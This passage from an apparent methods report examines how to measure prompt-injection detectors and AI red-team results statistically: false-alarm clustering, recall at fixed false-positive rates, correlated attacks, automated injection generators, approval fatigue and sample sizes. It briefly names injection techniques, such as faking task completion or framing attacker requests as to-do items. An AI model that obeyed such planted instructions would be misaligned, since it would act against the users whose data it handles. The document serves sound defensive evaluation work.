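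Screens within a task are rarely independent, however. An agent may take several steps on one web page, and if something on that page looks like an injection, the monitor may flag it each time. The average number of false alarms per task stays the same, at 50 × 0.34%, or about 0.17, but clustered alarms affect fewer tasks. If each affected task had three alarms on average, only about 6% of tasks would have any. Those tasks would be more annoying for the user, and someone whose regular websites trigger the monitor might see alarms every day while most users saw none.

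False alarms clustered somewhat within tasks in Liu's replay of 97 attack-free AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of tool outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. With about 3.5 outputs per task, it would have stopped around 70% if false alarms were independent, although some of the gap arises because tasks differ in length.

Dependence between screens from the same task also makes the interval for the false-positive rate too narrow. If OpenAI's 13,704 screens came from tasks of 50 screens each, there were about 274 tasks. If the 46 flags fell in 15 of those tasks, the share of tasks with a false alarm would be 5.5%, with an interval from about 3% to 9%. Publishing the number of tasks and the number with at least one flag would let readers calculate the actual share and its interval.

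### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Detectors have different default thresholds, so comparing their recall at those defaults can be misleading. A common solution, which Liu used for PIGuard, is to compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the false-positive rate should be very low when a company screens every request to its language model, including ordinary chatbot conversations, where users have little reason to attack themselves. Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks in that setting, but a default threshold treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally serious. The paper therefore reports recall at four false-positive rates between 1% and 0.05%, measured on about 24,000 items.

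Their own detector, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained for the purpose, did far better than earlier ones. The table shows its recall and what would happen if it screened 100,000 items, 100 of them attacks. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 500 | 15% |
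| 0.1% | 65.3% | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 50 | 49% |

At the strictest setting, about half the alarms would be real, but the detector would miss more than half the attacks. A report could correctly list 95% recall and 49% precision for this detector, but the two figures would have to come from different thresholds.

The area under the curve (AUC), a popular summary score, hides this trade-off because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no company would use. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. The PromptShield detector has an AUC of 0.998, out of a maximum of 1. Among the older detectors, Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M had the best AUC, 0.874, compared with 0.765 for InjecGuard. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Prompt-Guard-86M caught 12.8%. Meta had reported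 a recall of 71% at the same rate on its own data.

The false-positive rate also varies with the harmless items in the test. At its default threshold, Prompt-Guard-86M flagged 2.9% of the harmless items in PromptShield, compared with 69.0% in Rai's test. Jacob and colleagues counted only its "injection" label in the PromptShield test, not its "jailbreak" label, so part of the gap may come from how the testers read its output. They also trained a version of their own detector without chatbot conversations. This version caught 70.9% of attacks in application requests at the strictest threshold, compared with 53.7% for the full version, but it flagged more harmless conversations, so the better choice depends on the traffic.

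When testers fix the false-positive rate at 1%, the true rate may differ because they have to estimate the threshold from a limited number of harmless items. Liu's 1% threshold for AgentDojo came from 585 harmless tool outputs. One percent of 585 is about six, so the threshold depended on the six highest scores. Six flags out of 585 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 0.4% to 2.2%.

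The real uncertainty is larger because the 585 outputs include repeats. Liu replayed the same 339 tool calls with three attack templates, and outputs with nowhere to insert an attack were identical each time. The counts imply that 195 harmless outputs each appear three times, so about two distinct outputs determined the threshold. Two flags out of 195 are consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 3.7%.

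Setting a threshold for a stricter false-alarm rate requires many more harmless items. Even if all 24,000 items in the PromptShield evaluation had been harmless, only 12 of them would have determined the threshold for a rate of 0.05%. An error in the threshold changes recall considerably. The detector's recall was 18 percentage points lower at a rate of 0.05% than at 0.1%. A confidence interval for recall leaves out this uncertainty if it treats the threshold as known.

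Liu also chose thresholds on the same harmless items used for the evaluation, as did Jacob and colleagues. This favours the detectors, as Liu acknowledges, because a company has to set its threshold before it sees the traffic. Jacob and colleagues wrote that they should have used separate validation data and advised others to do so. Some detectors cannot reach the chosen false-positive rate. ProtectAI's first classifier gave its maximum score to so many harmless items that no usable threshold brought its rate down to 0.1%.

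### When low precision is acceptable

Low precision can be acceptable if a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. Operator's monitor paused the task and let the user resume it, so a false alarm might delay the user by a few seconds. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would cause 34 needless pauses for each attack it caught. Most people would probably accept those pauses to stop an agent from forwarding their private email to a stranger, which is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's decision to tune the monitor for high recall.

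The case is weaker when a flag has more serious consequences. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use. If a system deletes flagged tool outputs, one false alarm can ruin a task, and a pause can hold up an unattended job for hours. The benefit also depends on whether the attacks would have worked. If only one in ten of the attacks caught would have succeeded, the monitor would cause about 340 needless pauses for each attack it stopped that would have succeeded.

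Pausing protects the user only if the user takes the alarm seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence from a coding agent that asks permission before running commands. Users approved 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

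These results don't transfer directly to injection alarms. Permission requests are frequent and mostly routine, whereas a user of Operator might see an injection warning in one task out of several. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where mistakes mattered less than on their own projects. When Claude Code users were shown a plan for approval instead of a single command, they rejected 39% of the plans, so people do not approve everything automatically. Still, if users dismissed most alarms, a monitor with 99% recall would stop far fewer than 99% of attacks.

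Some designs make false alarms less disruptive by not involving the user. When Claude Code's scanner flags a possible injection in a web page or file, it adds a warning to the model's context and the task continues. Another option is to run a second, slower check only on flagged items. At one attack in 1,000 screens, 23% of the screens that Operator's monitor flagged would be attacks, so the base rate for the second check would be much higher. If that check had 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on those screens, precision would rise to 84% and overall recall would fall to 89%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless security article that triggers one may well trigger the other.

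## Related attacks, reused test sets and uncertain labels

The intervals given so far for the recall of Operator's monitor were calculated as if the 77 attacks were independent. They are too narrow if many of those attacks were variations on a few ideas. They may also be too high or too low if OpenAI had adjusted the monitor to catch the same attacks, or if some of the labels were wrong.

### Variations on one attack

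When red-teamers write several versions of one trick, a detector tends to catch or miss them together. Survey statisticians measure how much information such grouping costs with the design effect, a formula due to Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attacks in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two attacks in the same group. At ρ = 0 the outcomes are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the detector catches either the whole group or none of it. Dividing the total number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attacks that would provide as much information.

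If Operator's 77 attempts came in groups of ten with a ρ of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7 and the effective sample size about 21. OpenAI did not publish how the attempts were related, so the group size and ρ are assumptions. They are realistic for at least one other test, MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for the groups made MGSM's standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 (1.88²) and a ρ of 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

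The table shows the effective size of a set of 77 attacks under other assumptions.

| Attacks per group | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 35 | 23 |
| 10 | 41 | 21 | 12 |
| 25 | 23 | 9 | 5 |

New attack ideas add much more information than new wordings of the same attacks, which soon stop helping. Eight groups with a ρ of 0.3 can never give more information than about 27 independent attacks (8 ÷ 0.3), even if each group contains a thousand attacks.

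A quick way to widen the interval is to use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. With 98.7% recall and 21 effective attacks, the interval is about 82% to 99.9%, compared with 93.0% to 99.8% for 77 independent attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this only as a rough guide. The exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. Kaur recommends publishing the exact interval for the original counts alongside a second interval from a model of how the attacks are grouped.

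One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each group of attacks its own recall, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall average, and ρ determines how much the groups differ. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.3, a detector with an average recall of 93% has about a 19% chance of missing at most one of 77 attacks, compared with 2.5% if the attacks were independent. Under the same assumptions, the lower end of the interval for Operator's monitor falls from 93.0% to about 86%.

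That calculation assumes a value for ρ because Operator's result, with only one miss, contains almost no information about whether misses tend to occur in the same group. Methods that estimate the effect of grouping from the data therefore fail here. Miller's clustered standard error, for example, adds a term for outcomes that vary together within groups. With one miss in eight groups (seven groups of ten attacks and one of seven), it is 0.012, slightly smaller than the ordinary standard error of 0.013.

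A cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random with repeats instead of single attacks, does no better. For the same eight groups, it gives an interval of roughly 96% to 100%, about the same as the ordinary bootstrap. An estimate of ρ would have to come from other data, such as the misses of an earlier, weaker version of the detector on the same attacks.

Even with plenty of misses, these methods need many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites econometric work that puts the usual minimum at about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial for small sets. It starts with one prior for the overall recall and another for how much groups differ, then updates both on the results. In their simulations,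 its intervals had close to the intended coverage, but the simulated results came from the same model, which gave it an advantage.

Attacks from adaptive red-teaming depend on each other even more. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each based on the response to the last, as one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared knowledge. OpenAI created its 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, so publishing the number of sessions would be useful. Counting each session as a single case may be too strict for measuring a detector's recall, since one session can produce several unrelated attacks, but 77 attempts from five sessions are weaker evidence than 77 from fifty.

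### Automated red teams that repeat themselves

Programs can write thousands of attacks to enlarge a small test set, but research suggests that many of those attacks are the same one in different words. Zorz reported on this research in November 2026 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The research paper, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one works.

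The researchers ran each tool against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then used each collection to train a copy of the model to resist injections, and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack absent from both collections. The most successful of the three worked against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and against the other copy in 11.

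With 40 tasks, a gap of eight could be partly luck. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection gave the weaker result in three of the four comparisons, but after the first comparison the gaps were only one or two tasks. These results show that a larger collection doesn't reliably make a better training set, but they are weak evidence that it makes a worse one.

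In a separate analysis, He and colleagues measured repetition more directly. They had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They then condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring techniques, such as pretending the user's task is finished or presenting the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list. A language model graded how well the list explained attacks from a family the tools had not used, and they converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

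This score should have risen as a tool's collection grew if the tool kept finding relevant techniques. It levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell after the first two of nine checks. It reached about 0.60 for He and colleagues' own tool, which gets an extra reward for techniques not yet on the list. The grades are a rough measure of variety because they depend on a language model's judgement and cover only one family of unseen attacks.

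Both older tools already included incentives for variety, but these rewarded differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it earned its reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A test set built this way could have a tiny effective size. If 7,132 injections relied equally on 20 techniques, with a ρ of 0.3, they would be worth about 66 independent attacks. (The 20 is invented, since the point is only how little the total matters.)

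Researchers also create more attacks by combining parts. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a benchmark that measures miss rates on 4,900 contaminated inputs, built from 700 prompts in seven language tasks. Each prompt is used in seven inputs on average, and results for inputs that share a prompt are likely to be related.

### Finding near-duplicates

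Grouping attacks by hand is practical for 77 of them but not for thousands. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, grouped samples automatically when they evaluated their own detector, Gate, on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They cut each text into overlapping strings of five characters and put two texts in the same group if the strings they shared made up at least about 80% of all the distinct strings in the pair. They also merged groups that had a member in common, so if A resembled B and B resembled C, all three ended up together.

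Goehausen and Sousa used the groups to check for leakage, which occurs when a detector trains on one version of an attack and is tested on another. They divided the samples into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They did this once with samples assigned individually and once with each group kept in a single part. A higher F1 when samples were assigned individually would suggest that the detector benefited from near-duplicates.

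This is a sound check, but the paper gives no value for the gap. Gate's published results, including 95.4% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, come from the version that ignored the groups. The confidence intervals don't account for the groups either, because Goehausen and Sousa resampled individual samples. With the groups already defined, resampling whole groups would have been easy, and the large number of samples would have avoided most of the difficulties that affect Operator's 77.

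Comparing characters also misses attacks that share an idea but not their wording. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrasing, translation or encoding would defeat their method, and plan to add sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Results from He and colleagues suggest that embedding the whole attack may not be enough, because details such as email addresses can dominate the comparison. They embedded descriptions of the technique instead. An injection that combines several techniques belongs to more than one group, so the simple design effect no longer applies.

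### Repeated runs of one scenario

Agents and prompted detectors can behave differently each time, so testers often run a scenario several times. Counting those runs as separate scenarios is an example of what biologists call pseudoreplication, the well-known error of treating repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases.

The design effect applies here too, with m as the number of runs per scenario. In this setting, ρ is called the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from an agent's inconsistency on the same task.

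OpenAI's Operator card contains an example from a test unrelated to injections. OpenAI gave the agent web tasks involving biology tools and published results for three of them, with ten attempts at each. Operator succeeded twice on one task, never on another and every time on the third. The 12 successes in 30 attempts give a rate of 40%, with a Wilson interval of 25% to 58% if the attempts are treated as independent. But the intraclass correlation estimated from these counts is about 0.82, so the design effect is 8.4 and the 30 attempts are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. They measure Operator's performance on those three tasks fairly well but provide very little evidence about other tasks.

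More runs improve the measurement of each scenario. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the reliability of an average over n runs as n × ρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). With a correlation ρ of 0.82, five runs raise reliability from 0.82 to 0.96. That helps a tester find which of these scenarios an agent handles badly, but it doesn't increase the number of scenarios.

In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. The remedy is to average the runs for each scenario and calculate the interval from those averages, with the number of scenarios as n.

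Published reports do not always make this possible. Kaur examined the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which describes a test on 328 harmful prompts. In four cases, a response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of the prompts, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of these were harmful.

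The rate per response matters because users receive single responses. It can't be calculated by dividing 4 by 1,640 (0.24%), because the 4 counts prompts and the 1,640 counts responses. According to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. If each of the other three prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the total was between 5 and 18, or 0.3% to 1.1% of all responses. Even if the exact total were known, its interval would have to account for there being five responses per prompt.

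Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI developers and found only one harmful-response rate with both an exact numerator and denominator. None reported how strongly the results were correlated. Kaur proposes a template in which developers report the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt, and either an estimate of the correlation or an upper bound on it. Developers already have the data for these when they finish the test.

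### Attacks selected because they worked

The way testers choose attacks can bias the result, and a wider interval does not correct that bias. OpenAI chose its 31 injection scenarios because older versions of the Operator model had failed on them, and some of those failures may have been chance. If attacks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and testers keep every attack that works on its first try, those attacks will work on average only two thirds of the time on the second try, so an unchanged model would seem to have improved by a third.

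OpenAI avoided the simplest form of this mistake by also testing the model without mitigations, so the final model's 23% should be compared with 62% rather than 100%. But the drop was measured only on attacks that OpenAI knew about while it was working on the defences. The set could not include weaknesses that appeared only in the final model, because OpenAI selected the attacks using older versions.

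He and colleagues selected the 40 tasks in their experiment in a similar way. According to Zorz, they picked tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Their attack success rates are therefore for tasks known to be vulnerable, and would probably be lower on an average task.

The way attacks are selected can also distort a comparison between two detectors. If a company's test set contains only attacks that got past its old detector, the old detector's recall on that set is 0% by construction, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement. A fairer set would include every attack the red-teamers tried, or a random sample of them.

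### A detector updated on its own test

OpenAI's one-day update raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99%, but OpenAI may have measured this on the attacks that prompted the update. Both percentages fit a single set of 77 attacks, with 61 caught before the update and 76 after, although 79% also fits many other counts, such as 15 out of 19.

If the set was the same, the update reduced the misses from 16 to one. It may have improved the monitor's detection of a new kind of attack in general, or only of those particular examples. In the second case, the monitor's recall on new attacks might still be near 79% (61 out of 77, with a Wilson interval of 69% to 87%). The updated monitor's much higher interval would then apply only to attacks its developers had already seen.

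A small held-out set of attacks that weren't used in the update would help to separate these explanations. With 30 such attacks, a monitor whose recall was still 79% would have less than a 1% chance of missing at most one. Thirty would be too few to detect smaller differences, since a monitor with 90% recall would miss at most one about 18% of the time.

New attacks have to differ in substance from the old ones. If the same red-teamer rewrites the same trick, the detector may catch the new version for the same reason it caught the old one. Testers should assign whole groups of related attacks to either the development set or the held-out set, as Goehausen and Sousa did in their leakage check. They can also freeze the detector and test it only on attacks that different red-teamers write afterwards. Overlap with a detector's original training data, which Liu studied, can also inflate recall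 (see the later section on this).

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a detector on the same 77 attacks and publishes the best result. If each version's true recall is 95%, each has about a 10% chance of missing at most one attack, and the chance that at least one version does so could be as high as 64%. The chance would be lower in practice because similar versions miss similar attacks, but the best score would still tend to be too high. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, which would limit how often developers can tune against them.

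Choosing a threshold on the test data is a milder version of the same problem. To compare Gate with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa adjusted its threshold on each benchmark to match the competitor's false-positive rate, then scored Gate on the same samples. They acknowledge that this "double-dipping" slightly overstates its performance. The bias from setting one threshold on hundreds of samples is usually small, but it grows when the set is small or the developer adjusts many settings.

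Reusing the same cases can also make an interval misleadingly narrow. Goehausen and Sousa had results for 400 benchmark cases, while competitors had been tested on 380. They drew repeated subsamples of 380 from their own results and reported an F1 interval of 0.837 to 0.854. If they drew without replacement, as the narrow range suggests, any two subsamples shared at least 360 cases and could hardly differ. An interval for 380 new cases would be more than four times as wide.

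### Borderline cases and label errors

All these calculations assume that testers know which items are attacks. Leaving out the borderline attempt that Operator's monitor missed would raise its recall from 98.7% to 100%. That may be reasonable, but the same rule has to apply to the attacks the monitor caught. If ten of the 76 caught attempts were equally borderline, leaving out all eleven borderline cases would give 66 out of 66, with an exact interval starting at 94.6%, compared with 95.3% for 76 out of 76.

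That consistency is easy to lose, because people tend to look hardest at a detector's apparent mistakes. If reviewers re-examine only the misses, they may remove some "attacks" that turn out to be harmless, but they will never discover that an "attack" the detector caught was harmless too. Recall will then rise even if each correction is justified. Reviewers can avoid this by settling the labels before they see the detector's output, or by re-examining a random sample of its successes along with its failures.

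Precision is just as sensitive to labeling decisions. If reviewers decided that four of the monitor's roughly eight false alarms were real attacks, precision would rise from 90% to 95%, while recall would barely change (80 out of 81).

Label errors matter more as detectors improve. If 2% of the items labelled as attacks are harmless, a perfect detector will pass them and have a measured recall of 98%. A detector with 99% recall on the same set must have flagged some harmless items. When a published miss rate is around 1%, a reader can't tell whether the misses are detector failures or label errors.

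Public benchmarks contain labelling errors. Goehausen and Sousa describe a check for prompts that appear in several datasets with conflicting labels, and they have people relabel these prompts. They call such conflicts the most common hidden data-quality problem when people combine benchmarks. Some conflicts probably reflect different definitions of an injection. One definition may cover any text that addresses an AI model, while another may require a harmful request.

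The usual remedy is double annotation, in which two people independently label every item using a written definition. Their agreement shows how clear the definition is. Because two people sometimes agree by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If each annotator labels half of 200 items as attacks and they agree on 190, observed agreement is 95%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90.

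A third person can settle the disagreements, but the results should still show which items were disputed. Rai's test, for example, kept its six borderline records in a separate category. Suppose two annotators had disagreed about five of Operator's 77 attempts, including the one the monitor missed. OpenAI could then have reported 76 out of 77 with the disputed attempts and 72 out of 72 without them. The lower bounds of the exact intervals are 93.0% and 95.0%. Reporting both results would show readers how much the disputed labels affected them.

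## How many attacks a claim or a comparison needs

Operator's monitor missed one of 77 attacks, so OpenAI could claim with 95% confidence that the monitor's recall was at least about 94%. To claim recall of at least 95% with the same confidence, OpenAI would have needed 93 attacks with only one miss, and to claim at least 99%, it would have needed 473 with only one miss. Testers can calculate how many attacks they need from the claim they hope to make, before they write any attacks.

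### Supporting a claim about recall

A claim that recall is above 95% depends only on the interval's lower limit, so testers can put the whole 5% chance of error at that end. The intervals in earlier sections put 2.5% at each end, so the lower limit for Operator's monitor was 93.0% instead of 94%.

For a perfect score, testers can solve the equation behind the rule of three for the number of attacks. With R as the recall in the claim, they need

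R^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

For a recall of 95%, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 attacks. If testers want to allow one miss, they add the probability of exactly one:

R^n + n × R^(n − 1) × (1 − R) ≤ 0.05

This has no simple solution, but you can quickly find with a spreadsheet that the smallest n that works is 93. The table gives the number of independent attacks needed for other claims and numbers of misses.

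| Claim | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Five misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 103 |
| Recall above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |
| Recall above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |

Nuclear engineers use some of the same numbers. They run a reactor simulation 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and take the highest result, which has a 95% chance of exceeding at least 95% of all possible results. With 93 runs, they can take the second highest with the same confidence. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, found that this method gives very conservative estimates. For a quantity whose true 95th percentile was 1.645, the 59-run method gave 2.313, which is 41% too high. The 93-run estimate was 29% too high.

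Small tests fail many good detectors. A detector with 99% recall has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 attacks in the smallest test that can support a claim of 95% recall. Its chance of passing rises to 76% with 93 attacks and one permitted miss, and to 87% with 124 attacks and two permitted misses. A company that wants such a detector to have at least an 80% chance of passing should therefore plan for 124 attacks, about twice the minimum.

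The table assumes that testers fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose a team starts with 59 attacks, extends the test to 93 if the detector misses any, and extends it again to 124 if the detector has missed more than one. A detector with a true recall of 95% would pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time, instead of 5% with a fixed test size. Some statistical methods remain valid whenever testers stop, but they need more data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that one such method required 2.15 times as many questions on a public ranking of language models.

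A claim also needs more attacks when the attacks are related. If they come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the design effect is 3.7, so a claim of 99% recall needs roughly 1,100 attacks instead of 299.

### Comparing two detectors

Showing that one detector is better than another usually takes more attacks than supporting a claim about either. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If testers try each detector on its own set of attacks, the number they need per detector is approximately

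n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To separate 95% from 99%, each detector needs 282 attacks, or 564 altogether. Smaller differences need far more. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in a failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 cases on each side.

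Testing both detectors on the same attacks halves the number of attacks to write, since the same 282 serve for both. It often reduces the number further, because some attacks are hard for any detector and a shared set gives both detectors the same hard ones. Kotawala's formula subtracts the overlap in their misses from the variance. If the weaker detector also misses every attack that the better one misses, 189 shared attacks are enough to separate 95% recall from 99%, or about 200 with an exact test. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the shared design.

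Testers who use a standard calculator to plan a shared design can easily get a sample size half as large as they need. Many calculators are built for separate samples, and a common shortcut is to multiply their output by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, three of five common tools and formulas gave 515 questions this way, when the correct number was 1,028.

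The standard test for shared cases is McNemar's test, which uses only the attacks on which the detectors disagree. If the detectors are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose two detectors screen the same 77 attacks, one misses one attack, the other misses five, and they miss none in common. There are six disagreements, split five to one. The chance that six coin tosses split at least this unevenly, in either direction, is

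p = 2 × (1 + 6) ÷ 2⁶ = 0.22

where 1 and 6 are the numbers of ways to get no heads and one head. A result of 76 out of 77 against 72 out of 77 is therefore weak evidence that the first detector is better. To detect a real difference of that size with 80% power, testers would need about 220 shared attacks.

The exact test is somewhat too conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test report a difference that does not exist, across 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and correlation, with up to 100 pairs. The exact version did so at most 3.7% of the time, below its nominal limit of 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. This version did so at most 5% of the time and needed fewer pairs for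 the same power. In the detector example, it lowers p from 0.22 to 0.125, which is still inconclusive.

The test also depends on how many attacks both detectors missed, so it can't be run from the two totals alone. If the first detector's only miss were also one of the second detector's five, the detectors would disagree on four attacks, all in the first detector's favour, and the exact p-value would be 0.125. An exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, and with exactly six, all must favour the same detector. On 77 attacks, detectors with recalls of 95% and 99% would produce a p-value that low only about 9% of the time, even if the better one caught everything the weaker one did.

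Few test reports state such limits in advance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models are fair, is an exception. It calculates that with nine disagreements, the exact test reaches 80% power only if the true split is as uneven as 91 to 9. For a split of 75 to 25, the test needs about 30 disagreements. *Qistas* then increased one set from 30 pairs of cases to 50, and its software labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, has 45 scenarios per comparison. It publishes the smallest effect each comparison can reliably detect and marks significant results that fall below it.

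Testing more attacks does not make two scores comparable if they measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such comparisons of attack success rates to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Comparing two detectors' recall at different false-positive rates is a similar mistake.

They also show that the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can create a difference between two systems where none exists. In their example, half of all attacks truly succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false successes on the second.

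### From 23% to 20% on 31 scenarios

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3. OpenAI (2025) ran the same injection evaluation on the new model and reported a susceptibility of 20%, compared with 23% for the old one. The evaluation had 31 scenarios, so one scenario accounts for 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the published improvement.

As with some of the earlier figures, no whole number of scenarios gives 20%, and OpenAI published neither the counts nor an interval. If the new model resisted one scenario that the old one did not, and all other results were the same, McNemar's test would be based on a single disagreement and give a p-value of 1.

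Reliably detecting a fall from 23% to 20% would require about 250 scenarios if the new model resisted everything the old one had resisted, and about 2,900 if the two models' failures were unrelated. The earlier fall from 62% without mitigations to 23% is much more convincing. The model failed in about 12 fewer scenarios with mitigations, and if it failed in none that it had resisted without them, the p-value would be 0.0005.

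NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. OpenAI's two figures measure the first. They show that the new model was slightly less susceptible on these particular scenarios, which is all OpenAI reported, but they are almost no evidence that it is more resistant to injections in general. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the primary layer of defence.

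### How far a clean result should shift belief

The sample sizes for a recall claim depend on how unlikely a good score would be from a detector whose recall is just below the claimed level. Kaur instead uses the likelihood ratio to measure how far a result should shift belief between two specified possibilities. This ratio is the probability of the result under one possibility divided by its probability under the other. Kaur writes about harmful responses from a model, but the same mathematics applies to attacks missed by a detector.

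Suppose a detector's miss rate is either a (acceptable) or b (too high). A test of n independent attacks without a miss favours the acceptable rate by a factor of

[(1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)]^n

For 77 attacks with no misses, and miss rates of 1% and 5%, the factor is about 24. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards favour the lower one by about 24 to 1. A single miss multiplies the formula by a ÷ b, here 1/5, and reduces the exponent by one. Operator's actual result, one miss in 77, therefore favours 99% recall over 95% by only 4.6 to 1.

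The more harm an unsafe system would do if released, the more a clean result has to shift the odds toward safety. Kaur calculates the required factor by multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by the harm of releasing an unsafe system relative to the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, and a bad release would do 100 times as much harm as a delay, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100.

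Kaur's two theorems concern the largest test that anyone could afford. If that test has N cases and the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the higher one, a clean result can shift the odds by a factor F only when the higher rate is above roughly

ln F ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

By the first theorem, a test of feasible size can provide the required evidence above this boundary, and testers can calculate that size in advance. By the second, no feasible test without a failure can do so below the boundary, however varied its cases are. If the acceptable rate is half the higher one, 100,000 cases without a failure can even double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate only when the higher rate is above about one in 72,000. With 77 attacks, the higher rate must be above 1.8%.

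The table shows how many attacks a detector must catch without a miss to support each kind of claim. The last three rows compare the miss rate at the top of each column with half that rate. Kaur published the numbers for the three lower rates, and the 5% column comes from the same formulas.

| Claim | 5% miss rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector with this miss rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
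| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 27 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 89 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 178 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A test of any size gives an upper bound on the miss rate. Kaur argues that companies should publish that bound when their test is too small to support a stronger claim, instead of reporting only that they found no failures.

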